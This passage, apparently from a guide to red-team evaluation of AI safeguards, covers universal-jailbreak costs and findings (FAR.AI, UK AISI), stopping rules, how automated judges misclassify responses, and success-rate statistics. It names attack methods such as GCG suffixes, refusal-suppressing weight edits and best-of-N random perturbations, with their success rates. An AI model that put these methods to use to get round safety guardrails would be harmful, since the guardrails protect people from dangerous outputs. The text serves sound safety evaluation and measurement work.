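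By this method, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini. Both ranges exclude biology, where FAR.AI lists no universal jailbreak for either model. Grok is still the cheapest to break, but its domains rank differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary for general readers, calls cyber Grok's weakest domain, at $24. In the more careful estimate, cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four domains, at $206, so the $24 figure is a poor basis for deciding which of Grok's guardrails to repair first.

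The $14,200 figure comes from a statistical bound for searches that found nothing. It is the same for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with or without screening candidates first, although the formula should give different results for different prices and numbers of attempts. It is safer to read the figure as "none found" than as a price. The claim of a more than hundredfold cost gap is also less exact than it sounds, because FAR.AI compares an average with a bound. With the more careful estimates for Grok, the gap is between 69 and 139 times.

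None of these figures includes the cost of building the software or the risk of losing an account. They are useful for ranking the models but not for estimating an attacker's budget.

The summary also states that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that worked "across every domain we tested". The technical report contradicts this. The $58 buys an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and FAR.AI found no universal attack on Grok in biology, even with expert guidance. That is not strong evidence that Grok's biology guardrails are sound, because the automatic judges missed a third of the successful biology attacks in a check against human ratings. Even a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would therefore have scored about 67%, below the 75% threshold.

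### What UK AISI found in GPT-5.6 Sol

UK AISI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found universal jailbreaks for its cyber safeguards in every round of testing up to the model's release. Some let the model complete long tasks that involved searching for vulnerabilities or developing exploits. UK AISI often needed only hours to develop a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks did not seem to reduce the model's performance on public tests of offensive cyber skills.

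This account comes from OpenAI's system card. UK AISI's list of red-team posts includes no separate report on the model's safeguards, so the total hours and the share of requests each jailbreak unlocked are not public.

UK AISI had what OpenAI calls extensive grey-box access. Its testers knew the exact wording of the safety monitor's policy, could read the monitor's reasoning, and could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An ordinary attacker sees only that the system has blocked a request. Four private red-teaming organisations had similar help in tests that began on 3 June and lasted more than a month. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before the release on 9 July.

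OpenAI's reply to UK AISI was more cautious. OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks UK AISI reported, and it promised further joint testing. It did not dispute UK AISI's expectation that more red teaming would find similar jailbreaks. Elsewhere in the system card, OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and says it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

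#### How both results can be true

FAR.AI sent a fixed list of attacks, while UK AISI could change an attack after every response and could see why the last one had failed. FAR.AI also tested the model in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had worked on blocking the jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported. FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks are a tiny sample of the 100 million that its building blocks allow, and they include none of the dynamic methods. One method it left out is an automated technique that UK AISI announced in February 2026 for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

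The two teams may mean different things by "universal". FAR.AI counts successes on 72 separate requests. Davies, whose team has tested safeguards with most of the leading companies, describes universal jailbreaks in *State of Jailbreaks* as ones that let users carry out harmful processes requiring many interactions with the model. An attack could meet either standard without meeting the other.

The published evidence doesn't show which of these differences mattered most. To find out, UK AISI's testers could attack the released model without any inside information. If they still succeeded within hours, FAR.AI's zero would mainly be due to its use of fixed attacks. If they needed weeks, the inside information would explain much more of the difference.

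Results for GPT-5.5, the previous OpenAI model, show the same contrast. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking the final version. FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 either. UK AISI also took only a few hours to find a Fable 5 jailbreak for single cyber questions, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak.

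UK AISI's results matter even though real attackers lack its access. Inside information helps testers find a weakness faster, but the weakness exists either way, and attackers can spend months looking for it. FAR.AI's zero successes against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol matter too. Its attacks used mostly public techniques and cost little, and they worked hundreds of times on two other leading models. The resistance of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to these attacks makes them harder to break for anyone with only modest skill and money.

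A report of a null result should therefore describe the search. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it would say that 1,500 fixed attacks, sent through the API in mid-July 2026, produced no jailbreak that worked on 75% of the requests in any of five domains. As in Anthropic's test of its newer classifiers, partial successes didn't count, so an attack could have got dangerous answers to 50 of the 72 explosives requests without appearing in the results.

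### When to stop searching

Testers can't try everything, so they need a rule for when to stop. They should set it in advance, as they do the pass criterion.

#### A fixed budget

The group can stop after a set number of attempts, hours or dollars. A fixed budget is easy to plan and makes comparisons fair, but its size can decide the result. About 1.8% of FAR.AI's random attacks on Gemini were universal jailbreaks. If FAR.AI had stopped after 20 random attacks, it would have had about a 70% chance of finding none, and Gemini might have looked as secure as Fable 5. With 200, the chance of finding none would have been under 3%.

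The unit used to measure search effort also matters. *Risk Under Pressure* points out that the computing power attacks require can differ by orders of magnitude, so two searches with the same number of queries may involve very different effort. Similarly, UK AISI found that raising the computing limit in tests of AI agents changed how capable the agents appeared.

#### A falling yield of new failures

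The group can also stop when it rarely finds anything new. Suppose testers find nine new failures on Monday, five on Tuesday, two on Wednesday and none on Thursday or Friday. They may have found nearly every failure, or run out of ideas. FAR.AI's random search of Gemini found one universal jailbreak in every 56 attacks, which could have suggested that few were left to find, but the red teamer found almost one in every two using the same building blocks.

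Duplicates cause the opposite error. If testers count each new wording as a new failure, the yield may stay high long after they stop learning anything. Testers can address this by measuring how much two attacks have in common. An attack with parts A, B and C and another with parts A, B and D share two of the four distinct parts, an overlap of 50%. FAR.AI uses this measure in its cost formula to give less weight to near-duplicates. Testers could also use it to decide which failures count as new.

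When testers start finding fewer new failures, they should try a different method, different instructions or different people before they stop. If new failures then appear, the earlier decline was due more to the limits of the testing than to a lack of failures left to find in the model.

UK AISI has released optstop, a tool that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise or stable enough. This saves money when the aim is to measure how often a model fails on a given set of requests. But a precise estimate of that rate doesn't show whether a different kind of attack would work.

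#### A set level of expert effort

A third option is to require a certain amount of skilled work, such as 40 hours by an experienced red teamer. This comes closest to measuring how hard an attacker would have to work, which is what a creator wants to know. But hours from different tests aren't directly comparable. UK AISI needed six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5, while more than 1,700 hours of red teaming produced no full universal jailbreak for Anthropic's newer classifiers. The testers, their access and the definition of success all differed, so the ratio of hours doesn't measure the relative strength of the safeguards.

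Testers' familiarity with a system also affects how much they can find in an hour. OpenAI prefers to work with the same organisations from one release to the next because they already know its policies and safeguards. An outsider might need much longer to find the same jailbreak. As well as the number of hours, a report should therefore include who the testers were, what they could see and whether they had attacked earlier versions.

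The three rules work better together. For a test of what specialists can do, the group might set a limit of 400 hours, require at least 100 of them from people who have broken similar systems, and allow testers to stop early only if a change of method brings no new failures. The Wren test needs a simpler rule because its question already fixes the effort at ten hours per tester. A single dangerous component is enough for Wren to fail, but it is better to let the other testers finish their hours, because ending the whole test there would give Tolland only one weakness to repair.

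## Judging whether a response is a failure

The Wren test could produce up to 6,000 responses, and someone has to check them for dangerous components. The group's two malware specialists can read every response that contains code. A tester who runs an automated search with hundreds of thousands of attempts has to leave most of this work to software. The judge can be a person or a program, and the share of attempts it counts as successful is the *attack success rate*. In jailbreak studies, "success" means success for the attacker, so a successful attempt is one in which the model failed.

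### Not refusing and causing harm

The easiest criterion counts every response that isn't a refusal as a failure. A stricter one counts only responses that could plausibly cause harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of responses that meet the first criterion but not the second. One model, asked for fake news, wrote an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and noted that it was false. Another agreed to explain how to make a bomb but then gave a recipe for a sauce.

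The choice of criterion can change the measured failure rate by a factor of about three. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) used language models as judges to sort 900 responses into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. By the reference judge's labels, the tested model failed to refuse 52.0% of the requests but complied with only 16.9%. Some responses did the opposite of what the user wanted, such as explaining how to protect card data when the request was about stealing it. Counting these as evasions instead of refusals raised another judge's non-refusal rate by 8.9 percentage points, although the responses were no more dangerous.

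The right criterion depends on the request. For weapons and hacking, Wan and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model agreed and gave steps towards the goal, even if the steps wouldn't fully work. For fake news or insults, they counted only content that could cause harm, which excluded obvious jokes. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) lists some tasks that a model should refuse outright, including sexual material about children and synthesis routes for biological or chemical weapons. For these, a tester can count any response except a refusal as a failure, because a model that gives a wrong synthesis route has still complied, and a more knowledgeable successor might give a correct one.

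These criteria settle only whether a response is a failure. How serious the failure is needs a separate assessment.

### Word lists, classifiers, language models and people

| Judge | How it decides | Typical mistakes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Searches the response for phrases typical of refusals | Misreads unusual refusals, and harmful answers that contain a listed phrase | Almost nothing |
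| Safety classifier | Rates text with a model trained on examples of harm | Misses harm outside its categories; may flag a refusal that mentions a bomb | Low |
| Language-model judge | Follows written instructions for rating a response | Mistakes style for substance; changes with the wording and the cutoff | Moderate |
| Human expert | Reads the response and applies a written criterion | Can't check claims outside the expert's own subject | High |

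The word list that Wan and colleagues tested has 37 phrases, including "cannot", "never" and "is not". A response that gives every dangerous step and adds "never do this indoors" would count as a refusal. "I won't help with that" contains none of the phrases, so it would count as a success.

Language-model judges are more flexible, but a small one can miss every compliant response and still agree with a reference judge on most responses. In one of Bin Safi's sets of 900 responses, the reference judge labelled 128 as compliant. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that researchers can run on their own machines, labelled none as compliant, yet it agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of the responses. Most responses were clear refusals, so a judge that labelled everything a refusal would have agreed on 71.6%. Many of the attacks presented the request as fiction or history, and the small judge apparently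 treated this style as a sign of evasion.

As a free check, Bin Safi suggests counting how often the judge uses each label. A judge that never uses "compliance" needs a closer look. The study covers only judges that had to answer with a single word, so a small model that reasons first or has special training may do better.

People disagree too. Two of Bin Safi's annotators labelled the same responses and agreed on 85.0% in one set and 78.9% in another. Wan and colleagues point out that a programmer can judge whether code would work but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. A virologist is therefore a poor choice to judge malware, and the Wren group was right to appoint malware specialists.

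*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that submitting harmful material to a hosted model for judgement frequently got accounts suspended. Wren's testers can't use a hosted model as a judge anyway, because their rules forbid pasting dangerous code into other AI tools.

### Eight judges, the same responses

Researchers often rely on their judge's criterion for failure instead of setting their own. Wan and colleagues searched six major collections of computing and AI papers, found 433 that mentioned red teaming alongside a framework, taxonomy or guideline, and kept the 76 that applied red teaming to language models. Only five of the 76 developed their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or relied on whatever the judge had learned to classify as harmful. Classifiers were the most common judges, used in 39 papers, followed by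 language models in 35, word lists in 14 and people in 13, with some papers using more than one kind.

The researchers then tested how much the choice of judge matters. They sent 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, to two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using two attacks. One, called GCG, adds a computer-generated string of characters to the request. The other alters the model's internal workings to suppress refusals, which requires access to the weights. Eight judges from the reviewed papers rated all 2,080 responses, and one of the researchers labelled the 1,040 GCG responses by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts.

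The table shows the results for GCG. "Missed" and "wrongly added" compare each judge's verdicts with the 48 successes the human labelled across both models.

| Judge | Success rate, Llama-2 | Success rate, Llama-3 | Missed | Wrongly added | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Word list | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
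| HarmBench (classifier) | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, score from 1 to 5, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, safe or unsafe, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, score from 0 to 10, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

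The lowest and highest rates, 1.9% and 7.7%, describe the same 520 Llama-3 responses. Llama-2 looks weaker than Llama-3 under HarmBench but stronger under OpenAI Moderation. The human labels show little difference between the two models. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the difference under HarmBench could be due to chance, but the difference under OpenAI Moderation remains statistically significant.

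The two classifiers went wrong for different reasons. HarmBench missed 16 of the 26 labelled successes for Llama-3, and 14 of the 16 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 Llama-3 responses. The word list identified 32 of these as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. OpenAI Moderation takes only the response as input, so the word "bomb" in a refusal can be enough to trigger it.

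*Kappa* measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Plain agreement is misleading here because successes are rare. OpenAI Moderation agreed with the human on 92.3% of the responses, but a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 95.4%.

A judge can match the human's overall success rate and still mislabel individual responses. GPT-4o with the 1-to-5 scale gave the same rate as the human, 4.6%, because it missed 16 successes and wrongly counted 16 others. If a tester sent the creator this judge's list of 48 failures, a third of them would be false and 16 real ones would be missing.

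The success rate also depends on the *cutoff*, the lowest score that counts as a success. The same 1-to-5 scores gave a success rate of 4.6% with a cutoff of 3, but 1.3% with a cutoff of 5, which some papers use. The 0-to-10 judge's rate hardly changed with the cutoff because most of its scores were near 0 or 10.

All eight judges did find the second attack more effective than GCG, by at least 58 percentage points. An imperfect judge may therefore be good enough to detect a difference that large, but not to rank two models whose rates differ by a point or two.

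The judges' disagreements were also useful for finding failures. All eight judges cleared 918 of the 1,040 responses and all eight flagged 10, which leaves 112 in dispute. Someone who read only the 122 responses that at least one judge flagged, less than an eighth of the set, would have found at least 45 of the 48 labelled successes, because Llama Guard 3 missed only three.

The study has important limits. Both models are old and have public weights, so the exact rates may not hold for current hosted systems. All the requests were in English and came from one collection, the researchers ran GCG with less computing than its inventors did, and GPT-4o was the only language model used as a judge. The human labels came from a single annotator, and Wan and colleagues treat them as one explicit reference point, not as the truth. Another careful reader might have labelled some of the 48 differently.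 These limits don't weaken the finding that commonly used judges produce different rates for identical text.

### Other evidence on judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reaches a much harsher conclusion about automated judges. The paper compared four judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels on responses from four open-weight models. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than guessing, and their accuracy depended on the model, the attack and the topic. But people labelled only responses that another automated judge had flagged, because reading all the refusals would have cost too much. This left out most of the easy cases, so the judges would look more accurate on the full set of responses from a normal test.

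The study also shows why a judge can overstate the success of some attacks more than others. One attack tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, which gives the judge thousands of chances to raise a false alarm. In one comparison, this attack seemed the most successful, but it came last after the researchers corrected for false alarms. A tester whose search software uses a judge to improve its attacks should have a different judge, or a person, score the final results.

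Using several judges doesn't solve the problem by itself. On some kinds of request, the judges in this study were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlation among its judges.

In a more encouraging comparison, from *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people rated 136 of 300 responses unsafe and GPT-4o rated 150 unsafe. The totals are fairly close, but, as with the 1-to-5 judge above, they don't show whether people and GPT-4o flagged the same responses.

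### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

If we know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, we can estimate the true success rate from the measured one. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening, where a test also misses some cases and raises some false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges:

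*p = (q + sp − 1) ÷ (se + sp − 1)*

- *p* is the true success rate, which we want to know.
- *q* is the measured rate, the share of responses that the judge flags.
- *se* is the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of true successes that it flags.
- *sp* is its *specificity*, the share of all other responses that it correctly clears.

The judge correctly flags true successes, which make up *se × p* of all responses, and raises false alarms on another *(1 − sp) × (1 − p)*. These two shares add up to *q*, and solving for *p* gives the formula.

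HarmBench's results from Wan and colleagues provide a worked example. There were 48 labelled successes among 1,040 responses. The classifier missed 21 and caught 27, so its sensitivity was 27 ÷ 48, or 56.25%. It wrongly flagged 6 of the other 992 responses, so its specificity was 986 ÷ 992, or about 99.4%. It flagged 33 responses in all, a measured rate of 3.2%. Therefore:

*p = (0.0317 + 0.9940 − 1) ÷ (0.5625 + 0.9940 − 1) = 0.0257 ÷ 0.5565 = 4.6%*

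This must equal the human rate, 48 out of 1,040, because the error rates came from the same responses. The example shows that the arithmetic works, but not that the correction would be as accurate on new responses.

#### One correction, two models

Suppose a tester applies those error rates to each model separately. The published percentages imply that HarmBench flagged 23 of Llama-2's 520 responses and 10 of Llama-3's.

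| | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human label | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench, uncorrected | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| HarmBench, corrected with pooled error rates | 6.9% | 2.4% |
| HarmBench's actual sensitivity | 17 of 22 (77%) | 10 of 26 (38%) |

The correction makes the comparison worse. Llama-2's uncorrected rate was nearly right, but its corrected rate is much too high. Llama-3's rate moves only slightly towards the human figure. The gap between the models grows from 2.5 to 4.5 percentage points, although Llama-3's rate is slightly higher according to the human labels. The pooled sensitivity of 56% is wrong for both models, because the classifier detects about three-quarters of Llama-2's successes and well under half of Llama-3's.

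*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem with judges that marked exam answers. In biology, Google's Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. One judge's uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33.0 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but made the range of plausible answers too wide to be useful.

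This happened partly because of the formula's denominator, *se + sp − 1*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that guesses. The formula divides any error in the measured rate by this number, so an error of one point becomes 1.8 points at HarmBench's value of 0.56, and would become ten points at 0.1. Fiedler estimated a value of 0.09 for one judge's marking of Gemma 3's biology answers.

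Researchers therefore need to validate a judge on each model they compare and on each topic. Most of the Llama-3 successes that HarmBench missed were about misinformation, which a single sensitivity figure for "harmful requests" would hide. FAR.AI's automatic judges had similar trouble with biology. Differences between models also appeared in *MultiBreak* (2026), whose GPT judge agreed with people especially poorly on responses from DeepSeek and Qwen3.

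#### Models that rarely fail

The formula is least dependable at very low failure rates, where testers of hosted models are likely to need it. With HarmBench's error rates, the measured rate is too low when the true rate is above about 1.4% and too high when it is below. Below that point, false alarms can outnumber real failures, as they can with rare signs of psychosis in ChatGPT messages. If a model fails once in 1,000 attempts, over nine in ten of this judge's flags would be false, so the tester should read every flagged response.

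The corrected rate can also be negative. If the judge flagged only 0.4% of responses, below its usual false-alarm rate, the formula would give about −0.4%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024), a paper on medical testing, notes that such a value is meaningless. When this happens, the measured rate is too small to distinguish from the judge's mistakes.

If a judge flags no responses and never raises false alarms, the formula estimates a true rate of zero, even if the judge misses four successes out of five. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges that monitor AI agents in commercial use, concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge is almost no evidence of how common failures are. To find out, somebody has to read a sample of the responses the judge cleared.

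### Checking whether harmful advice would work

Most judges, including HarmBench, don't check whether a harmful-looking answer is correct. Wu and colleagues built a method that does, using a language model to divide the response into steps and check each one against web sources. The model then works out which steps depend on others and whether they are in a workable order. It scores from 0 to 1 how far someone could get by following the procedure, and a score above 0.25 counts as a successful attack.

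The researchers tested the new method on 154 responses in which models had given a harmful-looking answer with deliberate errors instead of refusing. Five existing methods counted between 57% and 96% of these as successes. The new method did better but still counted 42%. Nobody independently checked that every response was wrong, so some of the 42% may have been judged correctly.

Wu and colleagues tested whether judges notice steps in the wrong order, using 137 harmless how-to guides from the website wikiHow. They moved steps ahead of others they depended on, as if a recipe put icing the cake before baking it. StrongREJECT, a widely used judge, changed its verdict on only 1.5% of the guides it had originally accepted, while the new method changed its verdict on 61.0%. A simpler language-model judge with web search changed its verdict on 81.7%, but it had originally accepted fewer than half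 of the guides, and it also changed more verdicts when the new order still worked.

The researchers then re-examined responses that four public datasets had labelled as successful jailbreaks. The new method rejected 22.1%, 34.7% and 51.0% of the responses from three datasets, and none from the fourth. Nobody has established whether the method or the original label was right in each case, and the samples were small, at 49 to 77 responses each. Still, the results suggest that some published success rates count many responses whose advice wouldn't work.

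The older figures are still useful. The number of responses in which the model tried to help shows how well its guardrails hold. Testers can report it alongside the number of workable answers, which shows what an attacker could gain, as long as they label both clearly. For tasks that a model should always refuse, the number of attempts to help is the one that matters.

The new method also has limitations. It can accept vague instructions, such as "tighten until secure", that omit the details a person would need. It rates each response separately, so it can't detect an attacker who collects harmless-looking parts over a conversation. Checking 1,000 responses costs about $200 and takes nine hours if the checks run one after another. Wu and colleagues suggest running a cheap judge first and checking only the doubtful or high-risk responses, but they haven't measured how well this works.

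### A procedure for validating a judge

The tester should write a criterion that states whether a response counts as a failure if the model merely tries to help, or only if the answer is usable. The criterion may set different rules for different topics, and it should cover awkward cases such as jokes, fiction and advice on preventing the harm. A small pilot helps find these cases, and the tester should then finalize the wording before labelling the responses that count towards the results. The Wren group's list of dangerous components already serves as a criterion, though the specialists still have to agree on what makes a component usable.

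People who know the subject should label a sample of responses from every model and topic without seeing the judge's verdicts. At least two of them should label some of the same responses, because a judge can't be expected to agree with people more often than people agree with each other.

If failures are rare, a random sample of responses will contain very few. If a judge flags 300 of 10,000 responses, for example, the tester can read a larger share of those 300 than of the other 9,700, but must allow for this when calculating the error rates.

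| | Responses | Read by people | Successes among those read | Estimated successes in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 300 | 150 | 120 | 240 |
| Cleared by the judge | 9,700 | 300 | 3 | 97 |

Among the responses that people read, the judge caught 120 of 123 successes, which looks like a sensitivity of 98%. But each of the three missed successes represents about 32 others that nobody read. The estimated total is 337 successes, of which the judge caught 240, so its sensitivity is about 71%. The estimated success rate is 3.4%, compared with the judge's 3.0%. These estimates are very uncertain because they rest on three missed successes, so they need error ranges.

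To measure agreement, the tester should calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model and topic and count how often the judge uses each label. Kappa is a useful summary, but it doesn't show whether the judge mostly misses successes or raises false alarms.

If the judge gives scores, the tester can choose the cutoff on one half of the labelled sample and measure the error rates on the other half. A cutoff chosen and tested on the same responses may fit their quirks and make the judge look more accurate than it is. When people will read every flagged response, a low cutoff makes sense, because a false alarm takes a few minutes to read, while a missed success may never be found.

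**Readers need to know how responses were judged**: the criterion, the judge's exact version and instructions, the cutoff, and who labelled how many responses. Bin Safi also recommends reporting the count of each label, the compliance rate and the non-refusal rate. The tester should publish uncorrected rates beside any corrected ones, with the error rates used in the correction. If a model or topic has too few labelled successes to estimate the judge's sensitivity, it is better to leave its rate uncorrected and say why.

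## Calculating failure rates and over-blocking

Even if a judge sorts every response correctly, the tester still has to decide what to count. The denominator of an attack success rate can be the number of attempts, requests or techniques.

### Three rates from one log

Suppose a tester tries each of four techniques ten times on each of five forbidden requests, making 200 attempts in total. The table gives the number of successes in each set of ten attempts.

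| Request | Technique 1 | Technique 2 | Technique 3 | Technique 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rate per attempt is 8 out of 200, or 4%. The rate per request is 3 out of 5, or 60%, because requests A, B and C each succeeded at least once. The rate per technique is 2 out of 4, or 50%, because only techniques 1 and 3 ever worked.

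The rate per attempt estimates the chance that a single message works. The rate per request is more relevant to an attacker who keeps trying, and the rate per technique helps the creator see how many techniques it has to defend against. The last two rates also depend on how the tester runs and scores the test. If a technique had to work on three-quarters of the requests to count as successful, as in FAR.AI's test, the rate per technique would be zero. If the tester had made only one attempt with each technique, requests B and C would probably have looked safe.

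### Repeated attempts

If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, then after *n* attempts:

*chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A model with an average success rate of 1% per attempt will comply with 63% of forbidden requests within 100 attempts only if every request has the same 1% chance. Suppose instead that half the requests have a 2% chance and the other half have none. The average is still 1%, but 100 attempts per request will succeed on 87% of the vulnerable half, which is 43% of all requests, and no number of attempts will succeed on more than 50%. Because the average is the same in both cases, testers have to record attempts and successes for each request.

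The spread of these chances can reverse the ranking of attacks as the number of attempts grows. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tried several attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini with 159 harmful requests. With one attempt per request, a trained model that writes attack suffixes did better than software that randomly changes letters and capitals. The random changes were ahead by 15 attempts, and after 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests, compared with 75.2% for the trained model.

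Making 1,000 attempts per request is expensive, so testers may want to predict the result from 100. Putting each request's observed success rate into the formula above can underestimate the risk. If a request never succeeded in 100 attempts, its observed rate is zero, and the formula gives it no chance of succeeding in any number of attempts. A request with a 1 in 500 chance of success per attempt would usually show no success in 100 attempts, yet it would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts 86% of the time.

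Feng and colleagues instead fit a curve, called a beta distribution, to the way the chances vary across requests. This leads to a simple approximation:

*share unbroken after N attempts ≈ share unbroken after n attempts × (n ÷ N)^α*

The exponent α comes from the fitted curve, and a larger α means that the share of unbroken requests falls faster. If half the requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 20% will be unbroken after 1,000. In tests on GPT-4.1-mini and a small Llama model, predictions from 100 attempts were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the obvious method.

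The approximation assumes that every request eventually succeeds, so it overestimates the risk if some requests have no chance of succeeding. The judge's false alarms also inflate the result as the number of attempts grows.

### Intervals and results of zero

A rate measured on a sample needs a confidence interval. If a test were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true rate. Wan and colleagues found human-labelled rates of 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. The 95% intervals are about 2.8% to 6.3% for Llama-2 and 3.4% to 7.2% for Llama-3, so the test can't show which model is weaker.

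Detecting small differences in failure rates takes many more prompts than most test sets contain. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%.

If a test finds no successes, the true rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. So if 1,000 random draws produce no successes, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 0.3%.

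This bound applies only to attacks drawn at random by the same search method. FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so such jailbreaks probably make up less than 0.3% of the attacks its software would assemble. The bound doesn't apply to a determined person's chance of success, because people don't draw attacks at random.

Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each one to the last reply, has completed one trial, not a hundred. How much a failed campaign proves depends on how often the same campaign would succeed against a weak model and against a well-guarded one. If it would break 90% of weak models and 10% of well-guarded ones, a failure is nine times as likely with a well-guarded model, which makes it good evidence that the model is well guarded. If it would break 90% and 85%, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely. The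 success rate against weak models is 90% in both cases, so that rate alone doesn't show how much a failed campaign proves.

Testers can estimate the 90% figure by running the campaign against a model they know to be weak, which Kaur calls a positive control. The other figure is harder to estimate because testers need a model they know to be sound. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, not measured from real campaigns.

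### Why variants of one prompt add little

The rule of three also fails if the draws aren't independent. Suppose the 1,000 prompts are really 40 requests, each worded in 25 ways. A model that refuses one wording will probably refuse most of the others, so the later wordings add less information than new requests would. Statisticians estimate how much less with this formula:

*effective number of prompts = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)*

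Here *m* is the number of variants per request, and *ρ* (rho) measures how similar their outcomes are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Even with a *ρ* of 0.1, the 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 294 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures rises from 0.3% to about 1%. If all the variants of a request behave identically, there are effectively only 40 trials and the bound is about 7%. Kaur treats the formula as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the groups for published intervals.

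A tester can't estimate *ρ* from a test with no successes, because every outcome is the same. They have to take a value from a similar test that had some successes, or assume a high one.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, show how much the uncertainty in a result can depend on how responses are grouped. They sent 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models, five times each, and found that the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The 95% interval ran from about 15 to 30 when they allowed for repeated use of the same prompts, and from about 6 to 78 when they allowed for repeated use of the same models. The second interval is wider because the thousands of responses from Anthropic's models came from only four models.

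Developers don't always report which unit they counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic sent 328 prompts and found a response more harmful than a standard refusal for four of them, or 1.2%. But it had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and didn't report how many of these were harmful. The 1.2% is therefore a share of prompts, not responses, although a user receives only one response to each message.

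### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support their conclusions. They consider a comparison meaningful when the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and the test measures those quantities accurately. They find that jailbreak studies make the kind of mistake a medical researcher would make by calling a new treatment better because more patients survived two years with it than survived three years with the old one.

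Huang and colleagues reported that varying a model's settings succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for GCG, the attack that adds a computer-generated string. But their method generated 392 responses per request, eight at each of 49 settings, and used software to pick the most promising one for the judge, while GCG generated only one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will succeed, so the extra tries could account for much of the gap.

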